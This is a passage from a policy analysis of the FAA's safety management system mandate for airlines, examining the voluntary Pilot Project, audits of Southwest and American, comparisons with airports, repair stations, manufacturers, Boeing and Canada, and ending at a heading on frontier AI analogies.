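The FAA does not seem to have published acceptance dates by airline, so the evidence is a few announcements. The County's *FAA gives PenAir high safety marks* (2017) reports that PenAir, an Alaskan airline, joined the Pilot Project in 2010 and announced its approval in December 2017. The FAA had accepted the systems of Alaska Airlines and its sister company Horizon by October 2016, after a five-year effort (Avionics Magazine, 2016). Empire Airlines, which flies turboprops for FedEx and Hawaiian Airlines, had announced acceptance by January 2018 after a two-and-a-half-year project, which suggests it started after the rule came out.

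| Airline | Start of SMS work | FAA acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 2007 | 2017 |
| PenAir | 2010 | Announced December 2017 |
| Alaska and Horizon | About 2011 | Reported October 2016 |
| Republic | 2011 | About 2017 |
| Empire | Apparently 2015 | By January 2018 |

The early starters took much longer, and most of them finished only slightly ahead of Empire. But acceptance dates also depended on the FAA, which had no final rule to judge a system against until 2015. Alaska and Horizon said they had fully implemented their systems in 2012, while the FAA was still validating them. Neither was on GAO's list of airlines at level four in March 2014, so the FAA may have disagreed that they were finished. Volunteers probably had working processes earlier than other airlines, even if the FAA accepted their systems at about the same time.

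PenAir received approval less than three months before the deadline, yet described itself as among the first airlines in the country to do so. That may be an exaggeration, since Alaska and Horizon were more than a year ahead of it. But Ravn Air Group (2018), another Alaskan company, also announced its approval that January. If many airlines were this late, FAA field offices faced the rush of evaluations that the agency had warned them about in 2015.

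### A more cooperative approach to violations

In October 2015, a month after airlines' plans were due, the FAA also changed how it dealt with violations. Under what it now calls the Compliance Program, an inspector who finds an unintentional violation can open a "compliance action" instead of seeking a penalty. The airline works out why the violation happened and proposes a correction. Inspectors must still take enforcement action if the airline acted intentionally or recklessly, or if it is unwilling or unable to fix the problem.

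The FAA took far fewer enforcement actions against American Airlines after the change, with 310 from 2015 to 2020 compared with 572 from 2010 to 2015. It also opened 516 compliance actions in the later period, which brought the total up to 826. But American had merged with US Airways in the meantime, so the FAA had a bigger company to inspect.

The new policy suits an SMS because both rely on the airline to find the cause of a problem. It also makes the later audits harder to interpret. When an inspector accepted a poor explanation, the reason might have been inexperience with SMS, a belief that the FAA now wanted cooperation, or a heavy workload. The policy's stated purpose, however, was to get airlines back into compliance quickly, and it did not direct inspectors to tolerate violations.

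### How much practice had Southwest had?

Southwest took part in the Pilot Project but was not among the nine airlines at level four in March 2014, so it was then at level one, two or three. By 2012 its SMS already drew on employee reports, flight data, audits, and records of injuries and aircraft damage, according to a talk by Timothy Logan, the airline's director of safety, that Rosenkrans (2012) reports in *Shortsighted Rulebook*.

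Logan had difficulty combining all this. Pilots and flight attendants might report through different software with different categories, and injury reports did not include a flight number. No Aviation Safety Action Program covered ramp workers, who load the baggage.

Later events at Southwest are therefore weak evidence about airlines that had completed the project. They are better evidence about the FAA, whose local office had spent years watching the airline build an SMS before having to judge it.

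### Baggage weights

Pilots need to know how much an aircraft weighs and where its load sits, because both affect how it handles, especially at take-off and landing. Southwest's ramp workers counted bags and cargo by hand, and a gate agent typed the numbers into a computer that sent them to the pilots. Ramp workers made mistakes in counting and loading, and gate agents made typing errors.

The FAA learned of the problem in January 2018, after Southwest pilots began filing more safety reports about it. The airline disclosed a violation the next month, and the two sides agreed that Southwest would:

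- audit a quarter of its daily flights to see how often errors occurred
- investigate any discrepancy of more than 300 pounds
- report those of more than 1,500 pounds through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program.

The higher threshold came from Southwest, which had submitted an analysis showing that smaller errors did not affect safety. FAA regulations require "accurate" weights without defining the word. The agency used 1,500 pounds to decide which errors the airline had to report, but did not accept it as a definition of "accurate."

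The errors continued for nearly two years, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020). Between March 2018 and July 2019 there were more than 4,000 discrepancies of at least 300 pounds, although the number was falling. Each month, between seven and 24 errors exceeded 1,500 pounds, and the largest was nearly 7,000. Even if Southwest's analysis was right, it could not justify errors above its own threshold.

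Voluntary disclosure protects an airline from enforcement only if the airline stops the violation immediately. The local FAA office accepted repeated reports of a violation that had not stopped, and let Southwest combine several events into one disclosure. It also gave the airline extra time to find the cause and then more time to fix it, although the principal inspector did not believe the airline had found the true cause. The inspector defended this approach by saying that Southwest had rated the risk as low and that the approach reduced the office's paperwork.

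The FAA agreed that its Southwest office had at times failed to follow guidance, but it thought the danger was smaller than the auditors implied. It had asked its Alaska Airlines office to review the matter in July 2018, and that office judged the approach appropriate. The FAA added that miscounts rarely affected an aircraft's loading significantly. That may well be true, but an airline that wants to operate outside a regulation must apply for an exemption and show that safety will be equivalent, and Southwest was in effect getting an exemption without applying.

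### Eighty-eight used aircraft

Between 2014 and 2018, Southwest bought 88 used aircraft, mostly from foreign airlines. Before such an aircraft can carry passengers in the United States, someone must check its records and physical condition against US standards. The FAA delegates most of this work to private representatives, and it normally takes three or four weeks per aircraft. The representatives approved 71 of the 88 aircraft on the same day the repair station inspected them. They told the auditors they had relied on Southwest's summaries of the records to meet the airline's timetable.

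FAA inspectors began to find undocumented repairs on Southwest aircraft in 2017. The airline agreed to a two-year programme of checks and kept flying the aircraft. A paperwork review completed in December 2018 found 360 previously unknown major repairs. By October 2019 Southwest had physically inspected 39 aircraft and found undocumented, non-conforming or unverifiable repairs on 24 of them. The auditors calculated that these 24 had made more than 150,000 flights with up to 17.2 million passengers. The passenger figure counts everyone the aircraft carried and does not measure how likely an accident was.

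The original failure began before Part 5 existed, when people who were supposed to inspect aircraft and records did not do so properly, and it had little to do with SMS. The SMS mattered later, when FAA officials relied on Southwest's risk assessments to decide whether the aircraft could keep flying, even though such assessments are of limited use when nobody knows what repairs an aircraft has had.

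The auditors briefed the FAA on October 24, 2019, and the director of the FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation then urged the head of the agency to act immediately, possibly by suspending the aircraft's airworthiness certificates. Officials instead asked Southwest for more risk assessments. The FAA also brought the deadline forward from July 2020 to the end of January and said it would ground any aircraft that missed it. By January 8, Southwest had reviewed 67 aircraft and reported 125 problems with repairs to the primary structure on 38 of them. It had fully justified 19 of these repairs and replaced the rest.

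### Risk assessments that inspectors did not read

More broadly, the auditors criticized FAA inspectors for not consistently reviewing Southwest's risk assessments, because the FAA had never told them how. In one case, inspectors approved major changes to the airline's pilot training, including how to recover from stalls and bounced landings. An FAA manager called the changes the biggest in decades. Part 5 required a risk assessment, but Southwest had not done one and nobody at the FAA asked for it.

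In February 2019 a Southwest aircraft damaged both wings on the runway at Bradley International Airport in Connecticut, during the first of three failed attempts to land in gusting wind. The FAA investigated, identified the wind as a factor, and suggested that the airline consider including gusts in its wind limits. The agency did not know that Southwest had concluded in its own risk assessment that these conditions were not hazards.

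These examples show weaknesses in both the airline's SMS and its oversight. Southwest had a process for assessing changes, but did not use it in the first case and may have reached the wrong answer in the second. An inspector who read the assessments could have caught both.

Senior FAA managers told the auditors that local staff were not ready to oversee Southwest's SMS when the agency accepted it, because the FAA had rushed training and implementation to meet the deadlines. The Pilot Project had begun 11 years earlier, but the FAA put off writing oversight guidance until the rule was final, which left the office overseeing Southwest short of time.

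### Trouble inside the Southwest office

The FAA accepted all 11 of the auditors' recommendations. It had already replaced the local office's leadership in June 2019, and it promised guidance by September 2021 on how to evaluate risk assessments.

In its 2020 response, *The DOT OIG Report on Safety*, the pilots' union, the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association, argued that a new mindset was long overdue and that complying with every regulation does not guarantee safety. Southwest's best-known denial came that December, after a Senate Commerce Committee report also criticised the FAA's oversight of the airline. Southwest rejected the allegations of improper influence and said it had never interfered with the FAA's oversight, according to Travel Weekly's *Commerce report accuses FAA of lax oversight of Southwest*.

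The FAA's own investigators later supported much of the criticism. In a report that the Department of Transportation (2022) sent in response to whistleblowers, they confirmed the findings on baggage weights and used aircraft. They also found that representatives of Southwest and the pilots' union had pressed FAA staff to accept pilots' reports into the Aviation Safety Action Program before the facts were known, and had sometimes held back difficult cases until a more lenient FAA representative was available. The investigators could not confirm a claim that Southwest pressured mechanics to sign off unfinished work.

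Inspectors also doubted that their managers would support them. Two said that a senior FAA official had apologised to Southwest for the local office being too "heavy-handed", without first speaking to its staff. The investigators noted that the FAA had acknowledged cultural problems at both the airline and the agency since 2008, long before Part 5 or the Compliance Program. Better SMS training alone would not have fixed an office where inspectors expected their managers to overrule them.

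Southwest introduced new technology for counting bags, and its rate of weight errors stayed below 0.5 percent from September 2020. The auditors checked the data themselves and closed their recommendation. In a separate case involving 44 aircraft that flew with inaccurate weight data in 2018, the FAA proposed a $3.92 million penalty. Southwest paid $200,000 in 2021, and the agency deferred the rest because of the airline's corrections. The investigators still recommended an independent evaluation of the local FAA office, whose management team had changed 16 times since June 2019.

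### American Airlines and the 171 cases

American is a harder test of what the voluntary program achieved, because both it and US Airways, which it absorbed, had reached level four of the Pilot Project by March 2014. The FAA had also concentrated its advanced SMS training on the offices that oversaw the largest airlines.

Two members of Congress asked for a review after allegations that airlines were forcing mechanics to take shortcuts. The DOT Office of Inspector General published the results in *FAA Lacks Effective Oversight Controls To Determine Whether American Airlines Appropriately Identifies* (2021). The auditors took a random sample of 60 closed compliance actions from fiscal years 2016 to 2020, which contained 185 separate maintenance violations. They judged American Airlines' explanation of the cause inadequate for 171 of these violations, or 92 percent.

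| American's explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| No cause given, or the facts restated as the cause | 50 |
| Human error given as the cause | 121 |
| Thorough investigation, but no explicit statement of the underlying cause | 14 |
| Total | 185 |

In one of the 50 cases, the FAA found unlabelled aircraft parts on a recycling bin and on top of lockers. American replied that the parts had been found there and that it could not determine why. In one of the 121 cases, mechanics missed a step while working on cabin doors, and the airline wrote that "the Root Cause was complacency of the Supervisor". Even if accurate, this does not explain why the supervisor became complacent or why nothing else caught the mistake.

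A better investigation concerned mechanics who had recorded excessive pressure in hot tyres. American Airlines found that the manual did not make clear that the pressure in hot tyres may exceed the normal maximum. An airline that blamed the mechanics would have retrained them and left the confusing manual in place.

The figure of 171 does not mean that American had 171 unsafe aircraft or that all its corrections failed. The auditors also applied a fairly strict standard. They cited FAA guidance against treating human error as a root cause, which dates from October 2020, after the sampled cases. The idea was already common in the industry, however. Early in the Compliance Program, the FAA did not require written analyses, and American said it had discussed causes with inspectors in person. Some of the missing explanations may therefore have existed, but neither American nor the FAA could produce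 any record of them.

The repetition of similar problems is more worrying. Mechanics had failed to record required work in 29 of the 60 compliance actions, which is what one would expect if the airline kept correcting individuals instead of the system. Inspectors were poorly prepared to object. Of 18 maintenance inspectors who discussed their training with the auditors, five had no training in root cause analysis, and six of the other 13 said their courses weren't detailed enough.

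Inspectors accepted all 394 corrections that American proposed in these cases, and closed 20 of them before the airline could have carried them out. In one case, eight of 19 corrections were still up to five and a half months away when an inspector recorded that the FAA had validated them. Guidance allowed inspectors to close a case early if they tracked the follow-up inspection in another database, but they could not find those inspections when the auditors asked.

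### Who gets to accept the risk?

American rated 141 of 193 findings in the sample, or 73 percent, as low or very low risk. Many of those ratings may have been correct, but the FAA had not checked them. In one case, a mechanic recorded tyre pressure checks without using a gauge. American described the potential consequence as a failure to track its gauges properly, and rated the risk very low. It did not consider what might happen if a tyre had the wrong pressure.

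Another aircraft flew for 877 days with an emergency evacuation slide that did not work. American assessed this under its "accident or incident" category and rated it a moderate risk, which a director could accept. Under the "airworthiness" category, which the airline rarely used, the rating could have been serious, and a vice president or someone more senior would have had to approve the plan for dealing with it. The airline's choice of category could therefore keep a problem from reaching the senior managers whom an SMS is supposed to make responsible.

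Three FAA inspections of American's SMS within about a year produced very different results.

| Inspection | Dates | Inspectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | January 2020 | One | A problem on 1 of 21 questions |
| National review | October to December 2020 | One | No problems |
| Team | October 2020 to March 2021 | Six | Problems on 19 of 21 questions, with 27 findings in all |

The national review was superficial, with six broad questions and no new data. The other two inspections used the same checklist, which mainly covers whether an airline has suitable processes and managers with enough authority. One person did the first inspection and found no problems. The team that did the second went beyond the checklist and examined actual cases, including some that the local office had already approved. It found missing risk assessments, wrong categories and corrections that nobody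 had verified. American's SMS is unlikely to have got so much worse in nine months, so most of the difference probably came from how the FAA inspected it, and the earlier clean result was poor evidence that the system worked.

The FAA fully agreed with five of the seven recommendations and partly with two. It argued that it could not legally require an airline to write a root cause analysis. It also did not think the checklist needed changing, but promised guidance on using it more thoroughly. For team inspections, it proposed to expand an existing national programme. The auditors were not satisfied, because an airline normally gets a visit under that programme only once every five years. The FAA planned to begin new training on root causes and risk assessments by the end of 2022. It had received similar advice on root cause training in a December 2019 audit of its oversight of another airline,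 Allegiant.

### Oversight since 2022

The FAA's written policy now addresses several of these problems, including the use of risk assessments to excuse violations, which happened at Southwest. The FAA's *Safety Integration Division* page describes a branch that provides training and tools for the Compliance Program and tries to standardise how inspectors judge intent, risk and safety impact. The FAA also gave existing airlines until May 28, 2025 to comply with Part 5 as amended in 2024.

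Southwest came under scrutiny again in 2024. One of its aircraft descended to within 400 feet of the ocean off Hawaii in April, two others flew unusually low while approaching Oklahoma City and Tampa, and another took off from a closed runway. According to Air Freight News, Southwest had formed a team with regulators and its pilots' union to look for ways to improve its SMS before the FAA began a wider review.

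That review used the national team programme that the FAA had promised to expand after the American audit. The FAA announced that the review "did not identify any significant safety issues", according to One Mile at a Time's *FAA Concludes Southwest Airlines Safety Audit, Finds Nothing*. This is more reassuring than a clean result from a single inspector. But the announcement does not explain how closely the team examined Southwest's risk assessments, so it is hard to tell whether the weakness from 2020 remains.

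### Why accident rates cannot settle the matter

US airline deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures in a Senate report reposted by the International Federation of Airworthiness. Almost all of the drop came before airlines had to have a finished SMS. Some of it came during the voluntary years, but much else changed over the same two decades, including aircraft, training and the rules on pilots' qualifications and rest.

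After 2018 there were too few fatal accidents for a useful comparison. Suppose that without SMS there would be one every four years on average, and that SMS halves the rate. If accidents happen independently, the chance of having none in eight years is about 14 percent without SMS and 37 percent with it. Even eight years with no fatal accidents would be only modest evidence that SMS worked, and at least one would be quite likely either way.

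Individual accidents can also give a misleading picture of the mandate's effect. On April 17, 2018, less than six weeks after the SMS deadline, a Southwest engine failed, and debris entered the cabin and killed a passenger. It was the first passenger death on a US airline in more than nine years, but happening so soon after the deadline does not show that the mandate had failed. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The jet belonged to PSA, one of the nine airlines at level four in 2014. A collision with a military aircraft in controlled airspace depends on much more than one airline's SMS, yet this one accounts for most of the deaths in any count since the mandate.

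Less serious accidents are more common. The FAA listed an average of about 12 a year from 2001 to 2010 that an SMS might have mitigated, so a large change might show within several years. But someone would have to judge later accidents in the same subjective way, and the pandemic disrupted traffic in 2020. There is also no good comparison group, because every airline had the same deadline and most had started before it.

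American had gone nearly two decades without a fatal accident when the auditors published their report in 2021. That record did not reveal an evacuation slide that had been broken for 877 days, because an aircraft can fly safely for years without needing one. Measures more closely tied to hazards, such as Southwest's rate of weight errors or the share of American's corrections that inspectors had verified, are more useful.

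## Would the mandate have worked without the voluntary years?

Most airlines would probably have met a three-year deadline for an SMS even if the FAA had never run the Pilot Project. The project probably helped small airlines most, and it spared the FAA from seeing its first implementation plans all at once in 2015. There is little sign that it improved the agency's later oversight. These judgements rest on imperfect comparisons because no country or sector allows a direct test.

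### What the voluntary years would have to explain

Suppose the FAA had issued Part 5 in January 2015 with the same three years to comply, but had never run the Pilot Project. If the voluntary years mattered, fewer airlines would have had an acceptable SMS by March 2018, their systems would have worked less well, or inspectors would have been worse at judging them. Compliance is the easiest of these outcomes to study because the FAA reported that all 72 airlines met the deadline.

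But the airlines had other advantages. Many already had years of employee reports and flight data to build on. They had known since August 2010 that a mandate was coming, they could work from ICAO's framework, and they had three years to comply after the FAA issued the rule.

At least one airline seems to have met the 2018 deadline without the voluntary project. Empire Airlines apparently started in 2015 and had an accepted SMS after two and a half years. Six of the 83 airlines were outside the project in March 2014, and any of them that were still Part 121 carriers in 2018 also met the deadline.

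The airlines that started late could use software and guidance that the volunteers had already tried, and the FAA had already gained experience with other companies. Without the volunteers, no airline would have had these advantages, so the latecomers' success does not show that all 72 airlines could have met the mandate together.

### The same offer without a mandate

Airlines were not the only companies that the FAA invited to build an SMS. The 2014 figures below come from GAO.

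| Sector | Building an SMS in spring 2014 | Prospect of a rule at the time | Rule issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 77 of 83 | Congress had ordered one | 2015 |
| Airports | 9 of 545 | FAA was rewriting its 2010 proposal | 2023, for about half of them |
| Repair stations | 15 of more than 4,700 | No proposal | None by June 2026 |
| Manufacturers | About 6 of the 11 in an FAA trial, from a sector of some 3,000 firms | A committee was studying the idea | 2024, for companies responsible for whole aircraft, engines or propellers |

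Repair stations are the most useful comparison because they could join the same Pilot Project as the airlines, with the same four levels and the same branch of the FAA running it. The main difference was that repair stations had no mandate to prepare for, and fewer than 1 percent of them, 15 in all, took part. Even that count was probably too high, since most of the repair stations that GAO interviewed had dropped out.

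Companies that dropped out partly blamed the FAA for giving them too little support. One company in GAO's interviews, apparently a repair station, never began because the agency did not follow up after a first meeting. But poor support can't explain why thousands of others never volunteered.

FAA officials thought the airline rule might lead more repair stations to adopt an SMS. Airlines would have to consider the risks their contractors posed, so a repair station might want an SMS that its customers would recognise. Some might also need one to do business abroad. The effect was small, with 24 repair stations in the FAA's SMS Voluntary Program in October 2023, nine more than GAO had reported in 2014. In June 2026, the FAA still listed SMS as voluntary for repair stations.

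The expected mandate explains the difference in participation between airlines and repair stations better than size does. Many repair stations are small and have few people to spare for this work, but a third of airlines had ten or fewer aeroplanes in 2012, and nearly all airlines joined the Pilot Project. This weakens the case for the voluntary years, because much of the airlines' volunteering was a response to the expected mandate. Without that prospect, the project might have attracted only a few dozen committed airlines, since it had 26 when the FAA proposed its rule.

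### Airports and the limits of a proposal

Airports complicate this explanation, because they too had reason to expect a rule. On October 7, 2010, a month before its proposal for airlines, the FAA proposed requiring a safety management system at all certificated airports. Yet in April 2014, FAA officials estimated that only nine of the largest airports were building one.

However, the airport rule was only a proposal, and the FAA had no deadline from Congress to finish it, as it had for the airline rule. In December 2012 the agency said it would issue a revised proposal instead of a final rule. It was considering changing which airports the rule would cover, so a small airport that waited might never have to comply. Airports may also have had other reasons to hold back, including state freedom of information laws that could expose their safety records.

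They had not lacked trials. The National Academies, which published a review of the FAA's airport trials, described four of them between 2007 and 2012:

- In the first, 22 airports of different sizes spent six months comparing their practices with an SMS and writing a manual and a plan.
- Nine smaller airports did similar work in the second, so that the FAA could learn how an SMS might suit them. They did not have to put it into operation.
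- Three airports then tested parts of their manuals in practice over 13 months.
- In the last, 14 earlier participants had to collect hazard reports, audit themselves and carry out at least three risk analyses.

The FAA gave grants to 21 of the first 22 airports, so money for planning was available. But most of the airports had produced only written documents by the end of their trials. Thirty-one airports took part in at least one trial, and the FAA estimated that nine airports were building an SMS in 2014. If that estimate missed no smaller airports, at least 22 participants had not carried on. The Transportation Research Board, part of the National Academies, found in 2012 that lack of time and money had made it hard for participants to plan staff training.

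The trials also did not stop the FAA from proposing too broad a rule. The second trial, which the FAA designed to examine small airports, finished in early 2010, but that October the agency still proposed to cover all 544 airports then certificated. FAA (2016), the revised proposal, explains that the agency changed its mind after it read 65 public comments, revised its cost assumptions and searched more accident and incident databases. The agency compared five options, three of which appear below. The dollar figures are present values over ten years at a discount rate of 7 percent.

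| Airports covered | Number | Share of US passengers boarding | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All certificated airports | 544 | 99.8% | $233.3 million | $307.8 million | −$74.6 million |
| Hubs, busy airports and international airports | 268 | 98% | $225.9 million | $157.5 million | $68.4 million |
| Hubs and busy airports only | 177 | 97.5% | $216.9 million | $108.8 million | $108.1 million |

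Leaving out 276 quieter airports reduced the estimated benefits by about 3 percent and the costs by almost half. The narrowest option had the largest net benefit, but the FAA preferred the middle one because it wanted to include the international airports that ICAO's standard covers. As with airlines, the estimates left out the cost of fixing the hazards that airports found.

The FAA issued the airport rule in February 2023, almost 16 years after the first trial began. Airports had voluntary trials for five years and a proposed rule for more than 12, but few had built an SMS by 2014. This is good evidence that trials alone do not spread a practice through an industry. It is weaker evidence on whether trials make a later mandate easier to carry out, because the FAA tested SMS in actual operation at so few airports.

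### A trial that ended before anyone finished

The manufacturers' trial shows more clearly what a regulator can learn from volunteers. According to the FAA's *2012 Manufacturers Safety Management System Pilot Project Report* (2012), the agency picked companies of different sizes that made different products, including aircraft, engines and parts. It modelled the trial on the one for airlines and began with a two-day meeting in November 2010, which drew more than 200 comments from participants.

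One of the 12 companies chosen withdrew before starting, and another later left to build an SMS on its own. When the trial ended in December 2012, eight had reached level two, at which a company deals with known problems, but none had completed it. Completing level one took nine months on average, slightly less than the year airlines needed for their plans.

The companies already had mature systems for quality control and certification, so they help test whether earlier safety programmes explain the airlines' success. Eight companies compared their practices with the FAA's framework in detail and rated 79 percent of the practices as missing or only planned. That figure overstates how much work remained, because the companies chose the lower rating when unsure and the FAA thought many gaps needed only minor changes, while some gaps were a matter of wording.

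The companies did have other gaps. They knew how to find a hazard in a product, but many struggled with the idea that a management decision could also make an aircraft unsafe. They also had trouble setting safety objectives, and some thought they needed more experience with SMS before they could do so. Earlier programmes had given them many parts of an SMS, but had not led them to manage safety across the whole company. Miami Air had a similar problem when it tried to coordinate its flight operations and maintenance departments.

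The FAA learned from the companies too. Its framework originally had 143 elements, and the agency cut them to 49 after comments from participants in a trial that involved 11 companies and took about two years. Without the trial, the FAA might have imposed many of the other 94 on the whole industry. This is the best evidence from any of the trials that a voluntary phase can improve a regulator's requirements.

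The trial was much less useful for training FAA staff. The FAA had assigned a team to each company, but the teams had little to do because the companies progressed slowly. By June 2013 only two companies had submitted procedures for review, and the FAA conceded that its teams still needed to learn how to assess them. It had started the companies one at a time over 16 months, and concluded that starting them all within four months would have produced more data and given its staff more practice.

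The agency was slow to turn these lessons into a rule. An industry committee recommended one in October 2014, and an FAA plan called for a proposal by January 2016 and a final rule by June 2017, but the FAA did not publish its proposal until January 2023. By then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, and Congress had passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which required an SMS rule for the main manufacturers.

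The FAA opened a voluntary programme in 2017 for companies that design or make aircraft and parts. By October 2023, 30 companies had joined, but the FAA had accepted the SMS of only five.

### Boeing's ten years as a volunteer

Boeing took part in the manufacturers' trial and was one of the few companies whose voluntary SMS the FAA accepted. It had the money, the engineers and plenty of time to build a good SMS, so its failure to do so suggests that voluntary practice was not enough.

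The company had doubts from the start. In 2009 it told the FAA that it embraced the ideas behind SMS but expected only small benefits to its own safety and compliance. It wanted companies to adopt SMS voluntarily so that no regulation would be needed. It also worried that a rule might disrupt safety systems that already worked.

| Date | Boeing's SMS |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2012 | Boeing takes part in the FAA trial |
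| Spring 2014 | It expects to finish its SMS by mid-2015 |
| December 2015 | In a settlement with the FAA, it pledges to carry out its SMS plan |
| 2018 and 2019 | Two 737 MAX aircraft crash |
| 2019 | Boeing announces that it will extend the SMS, still under development, to the whole company |
| 2020 | The FAA accepts the SMS of Boeing's commercial aircraft division |
| January 2024 | A panel blows out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight |

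Boeing missed its own target by about five years, while the airlines met their legal deadline. One company is weak evidence, and an SMS for designing and building airliners may be harder to set up than one for flying them. But Boeing's delay fits the pattern among repair stations and airports, which also moved slowly when nobody could require them to finish.

In the 2020 Act, Congress also asked for an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and SMS. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel found that Boeing's written procedures followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but that they were complex, constantly changing and not organised in a way that let all employees understand their part in the SMS.

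The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Some employees, including Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the certification employees' management to make interference harder. The panel judged this an improvement, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

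The panel did not investigate particular accidents, and its findings don't establish that a weak SMS caused any of them. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members thought employees treated the interviews as an audit. Staff may therefore have been guarded, which would more likely have led them to hide problems than to invent them.

The January 2024 accident provides more direct evidence. Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing out of Portland when it lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant received minor injuries. Investigators never found the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summary of its investigation, blames Boeing for not giving factory workers the training,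 guidance and oversight they needed to follow its process for removing parts. That process was meant to ensure that workers put the bolts back.

In *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), a press release on the same investigation, the NTSB also concluded that Boeing's voluntary SMS was inadequate in the two years before the accident, did not find and reduce risks in advance, and had no formal FAA oversight. The FAA had accepted this system in 2020. Acceptance of a voluntary SMS therefore meant less than it might seem to, much like validation in the airlines' Pilot Project.

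A mandate would at least have required the FAA to oversee the system, but it would not necessarily have prevented the accident, because inspectors also have to use their authority well. A statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee drew on the expert panel's report to call for "a real SMS with teeth". But Boeing's process for removing parts already came under compulsory production rules, and the NTSB found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix repeated violations of that process. American and Southwest had a compulsory SMS, and FAA inspectors still accepted poor explanations and unchecked risk ratings from them.

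Boeing is therefore strong evidence against relying on voluntary practice indefinitely, but weaker evidence about a voluntary phase that leads to a mandate, because the 2015 mandate did not cover Boeing. In its 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA said it agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. In 2025 the NTSB recommended another independent review of Boeing's safety culture to help the company develop the SMS that the law now required.

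### Canada made the rule first

Canada came closer to trying a mandate without the long voluntary phase. Transport Canada, the federal regulator, required airlines to have an SMS from 2005 and let them phase it in over about three years. Airlines had some warning, because the department had announced its interest in SMS in a 1999 strategy called *Flight 2005*, but they did not spend seven years in a trial while the regulator prepared a rule.

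Transport Canada's inspectors had trouble similar to their American colleagues'. In a 2008 report, the Auditor General of Canada found that the department had not formally analysed the risks of the transition. It had moved staff from traditional inspections to SMS work without measuring the effect, and did not know how many inspectors it would need or what skills they should have. GAO reported a similar gap at the FAA in 2012, five years into the Pilot Project.

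The Auditor General returned to the subject in 2012 and reported that Transport Canada had completed only about two-thirds of the inspections it had planned for 2010–11. The auditors also found weaknesses in how inspectors planned and documented their work. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which investigates accidents, has repeatedly listed safety management among Canada's most pressing transport safety problems. It has warned that some companies with an SMS do not manage their risks effectively and that the regulator does not always notice.

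Canada also did not require an SMS at many smaller operators. After investigating a fatal air ambulance crash, its safety board recommended in 2016 that the government extend the requirement to all commercial operators. Small firms seem to have found SMS difficult wherever they tried it. According to FAA (2024), the final rule that extended Part 5, the National Business Aviation Association urged the FAA, when it proposed the extension, to consider small organisations' experiences under the Canadian and European systems.

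The Canadian experience suggests that a regulator can introduce an SMS mandate for airlines without first running a long voluntary programme. It also suggests that a lack of practice was not the main reason American inspectors struggled. Both regulators underestimated the staff and skills they would need. But the Canadian and American auditors examined different things at different stages, so their reports can't show which country's inspectors did better. Nor do they show how Canadian airlines' systems compared with American ones.

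### What a mandate alone would probably have produced

Large US airlines would almost certainly have coped with the mandate without the voluntary years. They had safety departments, flight data and money, and many had foreign partners that already worked under SMS rules. US Airways had needed at most about three years to set up its SMS. The FAA could also have withheld acceptance from an airline that missed the deadline, which would have given managers a strong reason to find the staff.

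Small airlines are a harder case. Miami Air had still not finished after about three years, even with a full-time analyst and an FAA mentor. Under a mandate with no voluntary phase, about 30 airlines of similar size might have needed that kind of help at once, from FAA staff who had never reviewed a plan. Some would probably have missed the deadline. Others might have bought a standard manual and changed little about how they worked, and inspectors who did not look closely would have accepted that as compliance.

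The free software and the guidance would also have been less mature. The manufacturers' trial showed how much an SMS framework can improve once companies try to use it. But the FAA could have gained most of this improvement from a smaller and shorter project. Twenty-six airlines had already joined before it proposed the rule, more than twice the number of companies in the manufacturers' trial. The later years of the Pilot Project mainly gave other airlines a head start on work they would soon have to do anyway.

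The voluntary years probably made less difference to oversight. The FAA's inspectors at Southwest were still unprepared after years of watching the airline build its SMS. They might have been even less prepared without the project, but the training and guidance that the FAA postponed until after the rule would have helped them more than extra years of the same experience.

### A larger test, due in 2027

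The extension of Part 5 will provide another comparison. The FAA published it in April 2024 and applied it to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies and the main aircraft manufacturers. This includes almost 1,850 charter operators and more than 700 air tour providers (NBAA, 2024). Existing operators have until May 28, 2027 to build an SMS. Manufacturers had to submit a plan within six months of the rule taking effect and have three years to carry it out. In the 2020 Act, Congress had wanted them to finish by December 2024.

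Few of these operators have practised running an SMS. Charter companies could join the Pilot Project from 2007, and later the SMS Voluntary Program, but only 45 of them, about 2 percent, were in the program in October 2023. Another trade group, the National Air Transportation Association, complained that the FAA had run no pilot program to test SMS at smaller operators. That overstates the gap, since small companies could volunteer, but the FAA had never designed a trial around their needs.

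The FAA made several concessions after reading the comments. It gave charter and air tour operators 36 months to comply instead of the 24 it had proposed, and it excused businesses where one pilot does everything from some requirements, such as running an employee reporting system. It kept the rest of the proposal because it had identified 35 charter accidents between 2015 and 2019, all involving deaths or serious injuries, that an SMS could have mitigated. As with the airline rule, that count depended on the agency's judgement about what a company would have noticed and fixed.

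The case for a long voluntary phase will look weaker if most charter and air tour operators build working systems by their deadline, and stronger, at least for small companies, if many of the small ones fail. But the result may be hard to interpret, because the FAA had to accept each airline's SMS before the 2018 deadline, whereas charter and air tour operators only have to declare that they comply. A count of declarations could therefore look as good as the airlines' record but be much weaker evidence that the systems work. To learn how many do work, the FAA would have to inspect a random sample of companies and examine actual cases, as its six-person team did at American.

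## Which voluntary arrangements in frontier AI resemble the pilot project?

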